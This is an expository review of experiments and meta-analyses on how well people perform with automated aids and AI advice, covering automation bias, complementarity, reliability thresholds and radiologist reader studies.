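Experiments on advice are easier to run, because a wrong answer can come up every few minutes without making the task strange. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) asked people to make yes-or-no judgements, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved their judgements. But people used these better aids less efficiently, falling further short of the best result they could have achieved by combining the aid's answers with their own.

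That sounds like a version of the middle-band claim, and it is worth working out why it isn't. In earlier work on a similar task, Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's. The best possible one weights each party by its sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well someone can tell two states apart and is zero for someone who is guessing. If the two parties' errors are independent,

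team d′ = √(person's d′² + aid's d′²).

Someone with no bias towards either answer has an accuracy of Φ(d′ ÷ 2). The table applies this formula to a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone.

| Aid alone | Best possible team | What the person loses by ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81.0% | 1.0 points |
| 85% | 90.9% | 10.9 points |
| 96% | 97.4% | 17.4 points |

Someone who ignores the 60% aid scores within a point of what they would get by using it perfectly, but ignoring the 96% aid leaves them 17 points short. People can therefore use aids much less efficiently as the aids improve, even if their habits stay the same and their scores keep rising. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, the better aids did help.

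The 2017 experiments show how large the shortfall can be. People judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images where the true split was 52 to 48. They used an aid that was right 93% of the time, and they performed most like the two least efficient of the seven models. It made little difference whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed how strong its evidence was.

In one of the inefficient models, the person tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid. In another, the person follows the aid on a random 93% of occasions, to match its reliability. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the coin gives 86.5% accuracy and the matching rule 92.1%, while the best possible combination gives 95.5%. Both rules fall short of the 93% the person would get by copying the aid every time. So at high reliability these teams did worse than the better of their two members,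 and there was no sign of a reversal.

A 60% reliable aid that doesn't help people is also different from one that makes them do worse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which people did worse with an aid than without it. It also cites an often-quoted threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which aids may do more harm than good. If that threshold is right, the harm comes from aids with low reliability, and making them reliable enough removes it.

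For people to do worse with a more reliable machine, they would have to ignore bad machines and then trust mediocre ones too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly reliance grows as a machine becomes more reliable. They showed 577 American adults ten demonstrations of an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions, with errors in one, three or five of them. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

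Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by six cents rather than 20, although the comparison is rough because success in the paid rounds also depended on the instructions participants wrote. People went on using a tool that failed half the time and were cautious about one that rarely failed. It also made no significant difference whether the failures came on diagrams that a person would find easy or hard. A reversal requires an abrupt change in trust, which is unlikely when reliance responds so weakly to errors. However, the experiment measured only how much people wanted the tool, and reading ten neatly summarised demonstrations is different from using a tool daily for a year.

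Kong and colleagues tested their theory of double-counted evidence on data that come closer to everyday use of chatbots. In ChatBench, a dataset published in 2025, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points. Kong and colleagues nonetheless estimate that GPT-4o would have done better alone than with a person, and that Llama-3.1-8b would have been about equally accurate either way.

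People treated the two models nearly alike, giving too little weight to both. This mattered more with the stronger model, GPT-4o, where the best level of trust would have added about 2.6 points, compared with almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8b. As in the dot experiments, the team did no worse with the better AI, but a gap appeared between the team's performance and the AI's.

### The recruiter experiment

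The main exception is an experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, gave some of them an AI's recommendations, and randomly varied the quality of those recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to select whichever candidate the AI recommended. The more experienced recruiters drove the effect, which rules out the explanation that only novices rely on a good AI.

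Random assignment makes this a real test of whether people can do worse with a better AI. The fall in time and effort fits economic models in which people work less when their work is less likely to matter. The experiment compared only two levels of AI quality, so it could not test whether performance recovers as the AI improves further. It also covered only one kind of judgement, and the participants were hired for the study and would never have to work with the candidates they chose.

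If recruiters do better with a worse AI than with a better one, an employer still needs to know how well the better AI does alone. Giving recruiters the worse AI makes sense only if they do better with it than the better AI does alone. Otherwise, the employer would get results at least as good by using the better AI without a recruiter.

### Doctors and a failing heart-sound AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) varied reliability more widely than anyone else and measured how people performed without the AI. They also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, with an AI that got worse.

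Schlicker and colleagues had 48 participants listen to 40 recorded heartbeats and classify each one as normal or abnormal, with an AI's verdict to help them. The participants, all of whom the researchers call physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

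Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen and answer first, and could revise their answer after seeing the verdict. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think for themselves before a machine's answer can influence them. Schlicker and colleagues could also use the first answers to track how well this half did without the AI.

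Unaided accuracy did not change significantly across the four blocks. Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants with the AI scored below the AI's own 90%. In each of the later three blocks, they scored higher than the AI but lower than people did unaided.

So the team did worse than its better member at every level of reliability, but never worse than both members. People did best with the most reliable version of the AI and badly when it was always wrong, so there was no reversal. The invented scores for Ada at the start follow the same pattern.

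Participants fell short in the first block because they rejected good advice, and in the last because they accepted bad advice. In the first block the AI was right on nine in ten recordings, so a doctor who copied every verdict would have scored 90%, almost nine points above the participants' average. Even if participants went along with every wrong verdict, they must have rejected at least about a tenth of the correct ones to score that low. In the last block every verdict was wrong, so the 58% score is the share of verdicts that participants rejected. They accepted the other 42%, which is automation bias.

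Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on the researchers' scale. But confidence fell too. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict, it fell even for those initial answers, although they were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stated accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

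Cognitive forcing did not help. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment, but in the last block the people who had committed to an answer first scored 52%, against 65% for the others. This gap does not prove that forcing backfires, because scores varied so much from person to person that the 12.5-point difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error. It is safer to conclude that the technique failed to protect people in the situation it was meant for, since their initial answers were right as often as ever but many of them gave those answers up.

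Several features of the design limit what the decline in scores can show. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so the AI's good performance in the first block may have led people to keep trusting it after it became unreliable. Someone who started with a 50% AI might treat it differently. Each block had only ten recordings, so the "90%" AI made a single mistake. The unaided baseline comes from only one of the two groups. The mismatch between picture and sound occurred in the same block as the fall to zero, so their effects cannot be separated.

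Zero reliability is also an odd point on the scale. With only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since anyone who noticed could do the opposite and score 100%. The AI carried no information in the third block, when it was right 50% of the time. None of this affects the result from the first block, where a team with a good AI did worse than the AI alone, a finding that recurs in most of these experiments.

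### Quiz teams that chose their AI

People do much better when they can see how the machine has performed and can act on that. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Teams chose two agents before each round, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

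On some questions, an agent could buzz in and answer for the whole team, with a penalty if it was wrong. Teams could mute an agent that they no longer trusted. In one game, an agent was 90% confident that a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat was Willy Wonka, when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Together, those eight got 79% of the extra points that muting with perfect foresight would have earned, although 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have.

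On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw what their two agents proposed and then settled on a final answer. Here people and AI together did better than either alone. Players wrongly stuck with their own answer in 3.9% of opportunities and wrongly gave up a correct one in 1.7%. Their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither they nor the agents had proposed at first.

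This result shows complementarity with machines ranging from well below to well above the middle of the scale, which counts against any claim that a moderately reliable AI must make people worse. The tournament favoured that outcome in several ways. Gor and colleagues had the questions written so that people and AI would find different ones hard. Players had two agents to compare, saw results quickly and cared about winning. Teams also chose their agents, so these data don't show what effect a randomly assigned increase in an agent's accuracy would have had.

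Even with a second agent, players failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time when one agent agreed with their wrong answer. Relying on the agents' stated confidence to settle disagreements picked the right side little more often than chance. Explanations that pointed to particular clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

### People who check AI for a living

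*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to paid inspection than to the tournament, where players wanted to win. The researchers recruited 416 people through an online platform to do the kinds of checking AI developers depend on, such as spotting deceptive answers, factual errors and dangerous plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict on each question.

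This study did not vary the AI's reliability, but it covers the region where the models predict the greatest risk of a team doing worse than either the people or the AI alone, because the two were almost equally accurate. Unaided, the three-person panels were right on 62.5% of the questions, Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%, and Google's Gemini on about 63.4%. The panels and the AIs were right on some different questions. Someone who always knew whether to believe the panel or Sonnet would have scored 78%.

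The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing which it rated highest. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those where it had high confidence and left the rest to the person. Panels scored 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the panels were right on different questions than before.

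| | Unaided panel | Panel with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the questions that the AI got right, the panels improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Each model was right about two-thirds of the time, so a moderate gain on those questions was enough to offset a large loss on the others. Total accuracy therefore did not show that the help removed more than a third of the useful corrections, which matters for an inspector whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

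Showing people several answers did not stop them from following the wrong one. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was correct, people picked the correct one only 11% of the time in a test of spotting deception and 16% in a test about values. Splitting questions into parts was meant to send the uncertain parts to a person, but on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

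Panels with Sonnet's help did worse than both unaided panels and the model alone, trailing the unaided panels by less than a point, while those with Gemini's help did better than both by about a point. Neither gap is strong evidence, because Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, which do not isolate the effect of the help. The whole deficit with Sonnet also comes from one set of 300 factual questions, on which accuracy fell by 26.3 points. Sonnet had web search when the researchers scored it alone, but not when it helped people. On the other 3,657 questions combined, panels with Sonnet's help did slightly better than unaided ones.

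The drop in corrections is much larger and appears with both methods. It also appears on detailed unsafe plans, where the stakes are clearest. Unaided panels judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues then tried to recover the lost potential by having software decide, question by question, whether to use the human answer or the AI's. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points lower than using only the better source, human or AI.

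Set side by side, the experiments support the three versions of the claim very unevenly.

| Study | Reliability of the machine | Which version it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 56.25% and 87.5%, steady or alternating | Complacency, but no reversal between the steady levels |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Rising to realistic levels | A falling catch rate; a reversal is possible but not established |
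| Bartlett and McCarley, 2017 | 93% | Worse than the better one |
| Bartlett and McCarley, 2021 | 60%, 85% and 96% | Less efficient use of better aids, but no reversal |
| Kong and colleagues, on ChatBench | A weaker and a stronger language model | Worse than the better one, with the stronger model |
| Dell'Acqua | A lower-quality and a higher-quality AI | Reversal, with no test of recovery |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% | Worse than the better one at every level, but no reversal |
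| Gor and colleagues | 30% to 80% | None: the teams showed complementarity |
| Shi and colleagues | About 63% and 65%, not varied | Fewer corrections of AI errors; worse than both with one method, by under a point |

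## What pooled analyses show

A single experiment can show a reversal, or miss one, because of the task its designers chose. Pooling many experiments helps average out the effects of those choices. Researchers have pooled experiments on people and machines to find out how reliable an aid must be before it helps, what happens as a machine takes over more of a job, and whether people working with AI do better than either the person or the AI alone. None of these analyses was designed to test for a middle band, but some of their data can be used to do so.

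### How reliable an aid has to be

The rule that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to be worth having goes back to a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people doing the same job without one. People could always check the raw data the aid used.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains Wickens and Dixon's method. They scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference, though a few comparisons got +2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to these scores against the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero, the break-even point, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

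Scoring by statistical significance loses information, because a large difference in a small experiment can count as 0 and a small difference in a large one as +1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. They left out several studies that lacked a proper baseline and added three others, which gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

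d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. To see how far this depended on the particular comparisons, they redrew the line a million times, each time picking 34 comparisons at random from the same set, so that some appeared twice and others not at all. The break-even point fell between 39% and 72% in 95% of these trials. No aid in the data was less reliable than 60%, so the lower half of that interval is extrapolation.

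The break-even point also depends heavily on two studies by one research group, in which people operated simulated aircraft and the aid helped with a lower-priority task. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid come from these two studies. In the other ten studies, people never did worse with the aid, so those studies alone give no break-even point. In the 19 comparisons where people had only one task, the aid always helped, even at 67% reliability. The apparent reliability threshold may therefore partly reflect whether people had one task or several.

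Even an exact break-even point would be a minimum reliability above which better aids help more and more, rather than a middle band. This kind of regression fits a straight line, which can't fall and then rise, so it would miss a middle band even if the data contained one. But Rein and colleagues list every comparison, so readers can look for a dip directly.

| Reliability of the aid | Comparisons | Median effect (d) | Comparisons in which people did worse |
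|---|---|---|---|
| 60–67% | 11 | −0.43 | 7 |
| 70–83% | 14 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 88–98% | 9 | 0.89 | 0 |

These rows mix different tasks, so it is fairer to compare aids within a single study. The best pooled evidence on reversals comes from the six of the 12 studies that tested two levels of reliability. The smallest gap between levels was 95% versus 98%, and the largest was 71% versus 96%. None of the six showed a reversal, since people always gained more, or lost less, with the more reliable aid.

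The data can't rule out a dip that starts below 60%. If people ignored very poor aids and began to trust aids at around 60% reliability, the harm in the table's first row would be the bottom of a dip. However, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* summarises earlier research suggesting that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. If so, aids below some minimum reliability do harm, and the harm grows as reliability falls, so there is no dip.

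A reversal also requires checking to fall quickly as a machine improves. In *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, Schuler and Yang pooled data from eight papers and theses in which people had an automated alarm and another task to do. For each extra percentage point of reliability, the share of the alarm system's judgements that people followed without checking rose by 0.8 points. If that share is f, reliability is r, and people are no more likely to check when the system is wrong, then unchecked errors make up (1 − r) × f of all cases. These errors become more common as the system improves only if f is below 0.8 × (1 − r), which is 20% at 75% reliability. The lowest share in the data was 26% and the average was 56%, so checking generally didn't fall fast enough to cancel the improvement.

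Any threshold also depends on how reliability is measured. The aviation agency was deciding whether to show warnings from a program called Conflict Probe on air traffic controllers' main radar screens. The program predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close. When Rein and colleagues counted the many pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, its reliability was above 72%, the top of their interval. When they left those pairs out, it was below 39%, the bottom. Similarly, one aid in their pool counted as 95% reliable although it caught only 40% of the targets, because targets were rare. The 70% rule is therefore little help to someone choosing a real system. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) puts the threshold at 75% instead.

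### More automation and harder falls

Other pooled evidence concerns the *degree of automation*, which is how much of a job the machine takes over, rather than how reliable it is. At a low degree, a program might show a pilot which nearby aircraft are a threat, and at a high degree, it might choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. According to the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. Wickens compares this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder.

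*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main evidence, a 2014 analysis by three of them and a colleague that pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and correlated degree of automation with performance. On average, more automation went with better performance in routine operation (a correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing a response.

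In one such experiment, people used a simulated robotic arm that worked perfectly for six runs and then received the wrong coordinates on the seventh. An autopilot gave better results than a simple guidance line on the first six runs and worse results on the seventh.

This evidence supports Norman's expectation of fewer but larger accidents better than it supports a middle band. Whether the extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Suppose it saves one minute in every routine case and adds an hour whenever it fails. It then saves time overall if it fails less than once in 61 cases. The 2014 analysis can't be used to estimate these amounts for real machines because it used ranks, which show which condition did better but not by how much. It also didn't find that results were worst at a medium degree of automation. Each step up tended to bring more benefit and more risk,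 and some researchers had recommended a medium degree as the best compromise.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that these results come mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One found that military personnel did worse in routine operation with more automation, one found that airline pilots did better, and two found no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation made no difference to the operators' performance but improved their awareness of the situation.

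Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect properly. The fault was in a plant valve, while the program that guided operators through their procedures kept working, and a program that helps people manage faults might well help them manage that one. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real difference. It measured awareness by asking operators which readings mattered rather than what the readings currently were. The operators' own ratings of how out of touch automation had left them did fit the lumberjack effect.

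The criticism about failures is the most damaging, because the effect concerns what happens when the automation itself goes wrong. But it also applies to much of the other evidence from professionals. Only one experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning's table, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after taking over from failed automation, and it found no effect. One null result can't show whether professionals are immune. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work, while Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

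### People, AI and both together

The largest pooled analysis with all the necessary baselines covers AI advice. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment scored the human alone, the AI alone and the team. They used Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, measures differences in units of standard deviation.

| Team compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
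|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, teams did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, but clearly better than the weaker one. The paper's description of teams as performing "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone" can mislead, because it sounds as if teams did worse than both. The last row of the table shows that this was not true on average. Teams also beat their weaker member on average in every subgroup that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, including experts, non-experts and every type of task.

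Individual teams varied widely, though. If the true differences followed a bell curve with the spread Vaccaro and colleagues estimate, about a fifth of teams would score below both baselines. This figure is rough, since a few very large gains would widen the spread and inflate it. Still, the average doesn't rule out teams doing worse than both baselines in particular settings.

The result depended strongly on which partner was better alone. The team beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, which is why the overall average is negative. More tasks favouring the human could have made it positive.

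Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. In the model of choosing between two answers, these people would have a higher q, the probability of picking the right answer when they and the AI disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in seven medical data sets. The AI usefully corrected the humans' errors in all seven. Teams beat both partners in three of them. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided humans, and the humans did not correct its errors well enough.

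People did better with the stronger AIs, although their teams fell further short of what those AIs could do alone. Compared with the human alone, teams gained more when the AI was the stronger partner (0.74) than when it was the weaker one (0.40). The split arises because teams are judged against the better partner working alone, and that standard rises once the AI is the better partner.

The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among options or give a number, teams scored 0.27 below the better partner. When they created open-ended work such as text or images, teams scored 0.19 above. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. A possible reason is that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments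 the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given its answer, made no significant difference on average.

These experiments mostly predate chatbots. In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat people without it by 0.53, slightly less than in the earlier data. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. That gap had seemed to be closing in the earlier data, from about 0.5 in experiments from 2020 and 2021 to about zero in those from 2022 and 2023. The update covers different tasks as well as different AIs, so it doesn't show that teams have become worse, but it gives no sign that more capable AI has closed the gap.

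### Is there a dip in the middle?

Vaccaro and colleagues came closest to plotting team results against AI accuracy in the supplement to their 2024 paper. They charted 315 comparisons from decision tasks, with human accuracy on one axis and AI accuracy on the other. The colour of each point shows whether the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone, which it did in 44% of cases. Most of the failures were cases where the AI was more accurate than the human, and most of the successes were cases where it was less accurate. The dividing line they describe is where human and AI accuracy are equal, rather than any fixed level of AI accuracy.

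The chart is a poor test for a dip because its colours show whether a team won or lost, but not by how much. The points also come from different tasks, some much harder than others. Differences between tasks could therefore cause a fall in team scores at middling AI accuracy, or obscure a real reversal. The within-study comparisons in Rein and colleagues' data avoid this problem, but they cover only six studies and stop at 98% reliability.

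The experiments may also make people look worse at using AI than they would be with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded what participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people made 30 judgements in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave this feedback.

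| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Comparisons in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

The figures measure how far teams performed above or below the better partner. Explanations seem to have helped when people got feedback that let them find out whether to believe the explanations, and to have hurt when they didn't. The evidence is thin. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and the plausible range for that group runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the quiz tournament, where players saw results quickly and learned which agents to mute.

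Berger and colleagues also recorded features that make the 2024 data a weak test of complacency. In all 370 comparisons, people had only one task, and complacency disappeared under that condition in the cockpit experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. Only two comparisons involved a system that would act unless the person vetoed it, so the data provide almost no evidence about the supervision arrangement. And with only 30 judgements each, most participants would never see a highly reliable AI fail.

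## Experiments with radiologists

People in the pooled experiments typically had no practice at the task. Radiologists interpret images for a living, so experiments with them can show whether skilled people make better use of AI.

The usual experiment is a *reader study*, in which radiologists (the "readers") interpret old images with and without an AI's help. Researchers choose images whose diagnosis they already know. Often each reader sees the same images twice, several weeks apart, so that they forget their earlier answers. The researchers score every answer against a reference standard, such as a biopsy, years of follow-up or the judgement of an expert panel. They can also score the AI alone on the same images, which lets them compare radiologists using AI with both radiologists alone and the AI alone.

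### A good AI that did not help

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. Radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with clinical history added, or with both added. They gave their own probability for each finding and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Before starting, they saw 50 examples of the AI's output and learned how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research.

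Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions, and 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Five chest radiology specialists set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

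The AI alone scored higher than 78% of the radiologists. The score is the chance that a random patient with the finding is given a higher probability of having it than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have scored 0.88.

Yet radiologists did no better with the AI than without it. When they had only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the panel's verdict by an average of 22.6 points out of 100. Seeing the AI's predictions increased this error by 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points. The AI did influence the radiologists, whose probabilities moved about 18% closer to its predictions. There was also no sign that they made less effort. They spent about 4% longer on each patient when they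 had the AI, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, spent less time on résumés when they had a better AI.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose answer is treated as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the expert panel with the average view of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists. By that standard, access to the AI also made radiologists slightly worse, by 0.8 to 1.9 points when they had no clinical history. A standard built from unaided readings may favour unaided readers, so the panel is probably the fairer standard. But the claim that these radiologists did worse than the AI depends on trusting the panel's five experts over a larger number of their colleagues.

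### Confident and uncertain predictions

The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it put the chance of a finding below 20%, and worse when it put the chance between 20% and 60%. Too few patients had predictions above 60% to determine the effect in that range, so "confident" here mostly means confident that a finding was absent. The AI's help also improved radiologists' performance when they were unsure of their own answer and worsened it when they were sure that a finding was absent.

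When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. Radiologists did better without seeing the AI's prediction when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two errors. One is underweighting the AI. They fitted an equation for how a radiologist's opinion changes, using log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up:

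log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. But underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, still gets part of the benefit.

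The harm comes from the other error, the double-counting that Kong and colleagues modelled, in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and that for one patient the radiologist estimates a 50% chance and the AI predicts 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will reason that 30% is twice the usual rate, so the finding is more likely than they first thought. This raises their estimate from 50% to 71% if they give the prediction full weight, and to 56% at a weight of 0.26. But the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow on the X-ray, interpreted as weaker evidence of disease, in which case the radiologist's estimate should have stayed the same or fallen. If the patient doesn't have the finding, the new estimate is less accurate than both the radiologist's first estimate and the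 AI's prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap should have affected them, then compared the actual results with an ideal reasoner's.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A revision in the right direction, and no larger than justified | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
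| A revision in the right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| A revision in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to an increase in error of about 0.2 points, which is close to the null average. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, but the harm from uncertain predictions doesn't depend on it, since that harm appears in the raw comparison.

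The balance of errors may differ between professions. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, about another experiment, in which fact-checkers did worse than a confident AI would have done alone. Their main error was overrating their own information.

### A band across cases or across tools

If an AI's probabilities are accurate, its predictions are least reliable near 50%. Answering "absent" at a probability of 5% will be right 95% of the time, while either answer at 50% will be right half the time. So when an AI helps with confident predictions and harms with uncertain ones, the harm comes from its least reliable predictions. This fits the minimum reliability found in pooled studies of imperfect aids, rather than a middle band with better results on both sides.

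It is hard to say exactly where on the reliability scale the harm began, because this AI's probabilities were too high. They averaged about 30%, while the expert panel judged that only about 15% of the findings were present. When the AI gave a 40% chance, the true chance may therefore have been much lower.

The pattern also compares different cases handled by one tool, whereas someone choosing between two tools needs to know how much each helps across all cases. A better tool would presumably make more confident predictions and fewer uncertain ones, so it would help radiologists more if they responded to each kind as they did here. It would help them less only if they responded differently because the tool was better, for example by checking less, and an experiment with one tool can't test for that.

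A weaker tool might still produce a better team for a reason other than keeping people alert. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that developers train an AI on information its users lack, even if this makes the AI somewhat less accurate. The AI's information would then overlap less with its users' own, so they would have less evidence to count twice.

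Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases of possible lung opacity between the AI tool they used, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with the AI. Under the best division, radiologists handle only 51% of cases even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, and they handle most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

### Skill and the quality of the advice

In the same experiment, 48% of radiologists did better with the AI on the two main findings. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to find out who gains, using data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. The AI's effect on individuals ranged from 1.3 points more error to 1.4 points less, while radiologists' average errors without it ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology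 and having used AI tools before did not predict who benefited, and unaided skill did not reliably predict it.

A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided cases will look unskilled and will probably do better next time, with or without AI, so low skill can easily appear linked to large gains from AI. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of patients and the benefit from AI on another. When they didn't separate the patients this way, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add roughly a third of a point of benefit.

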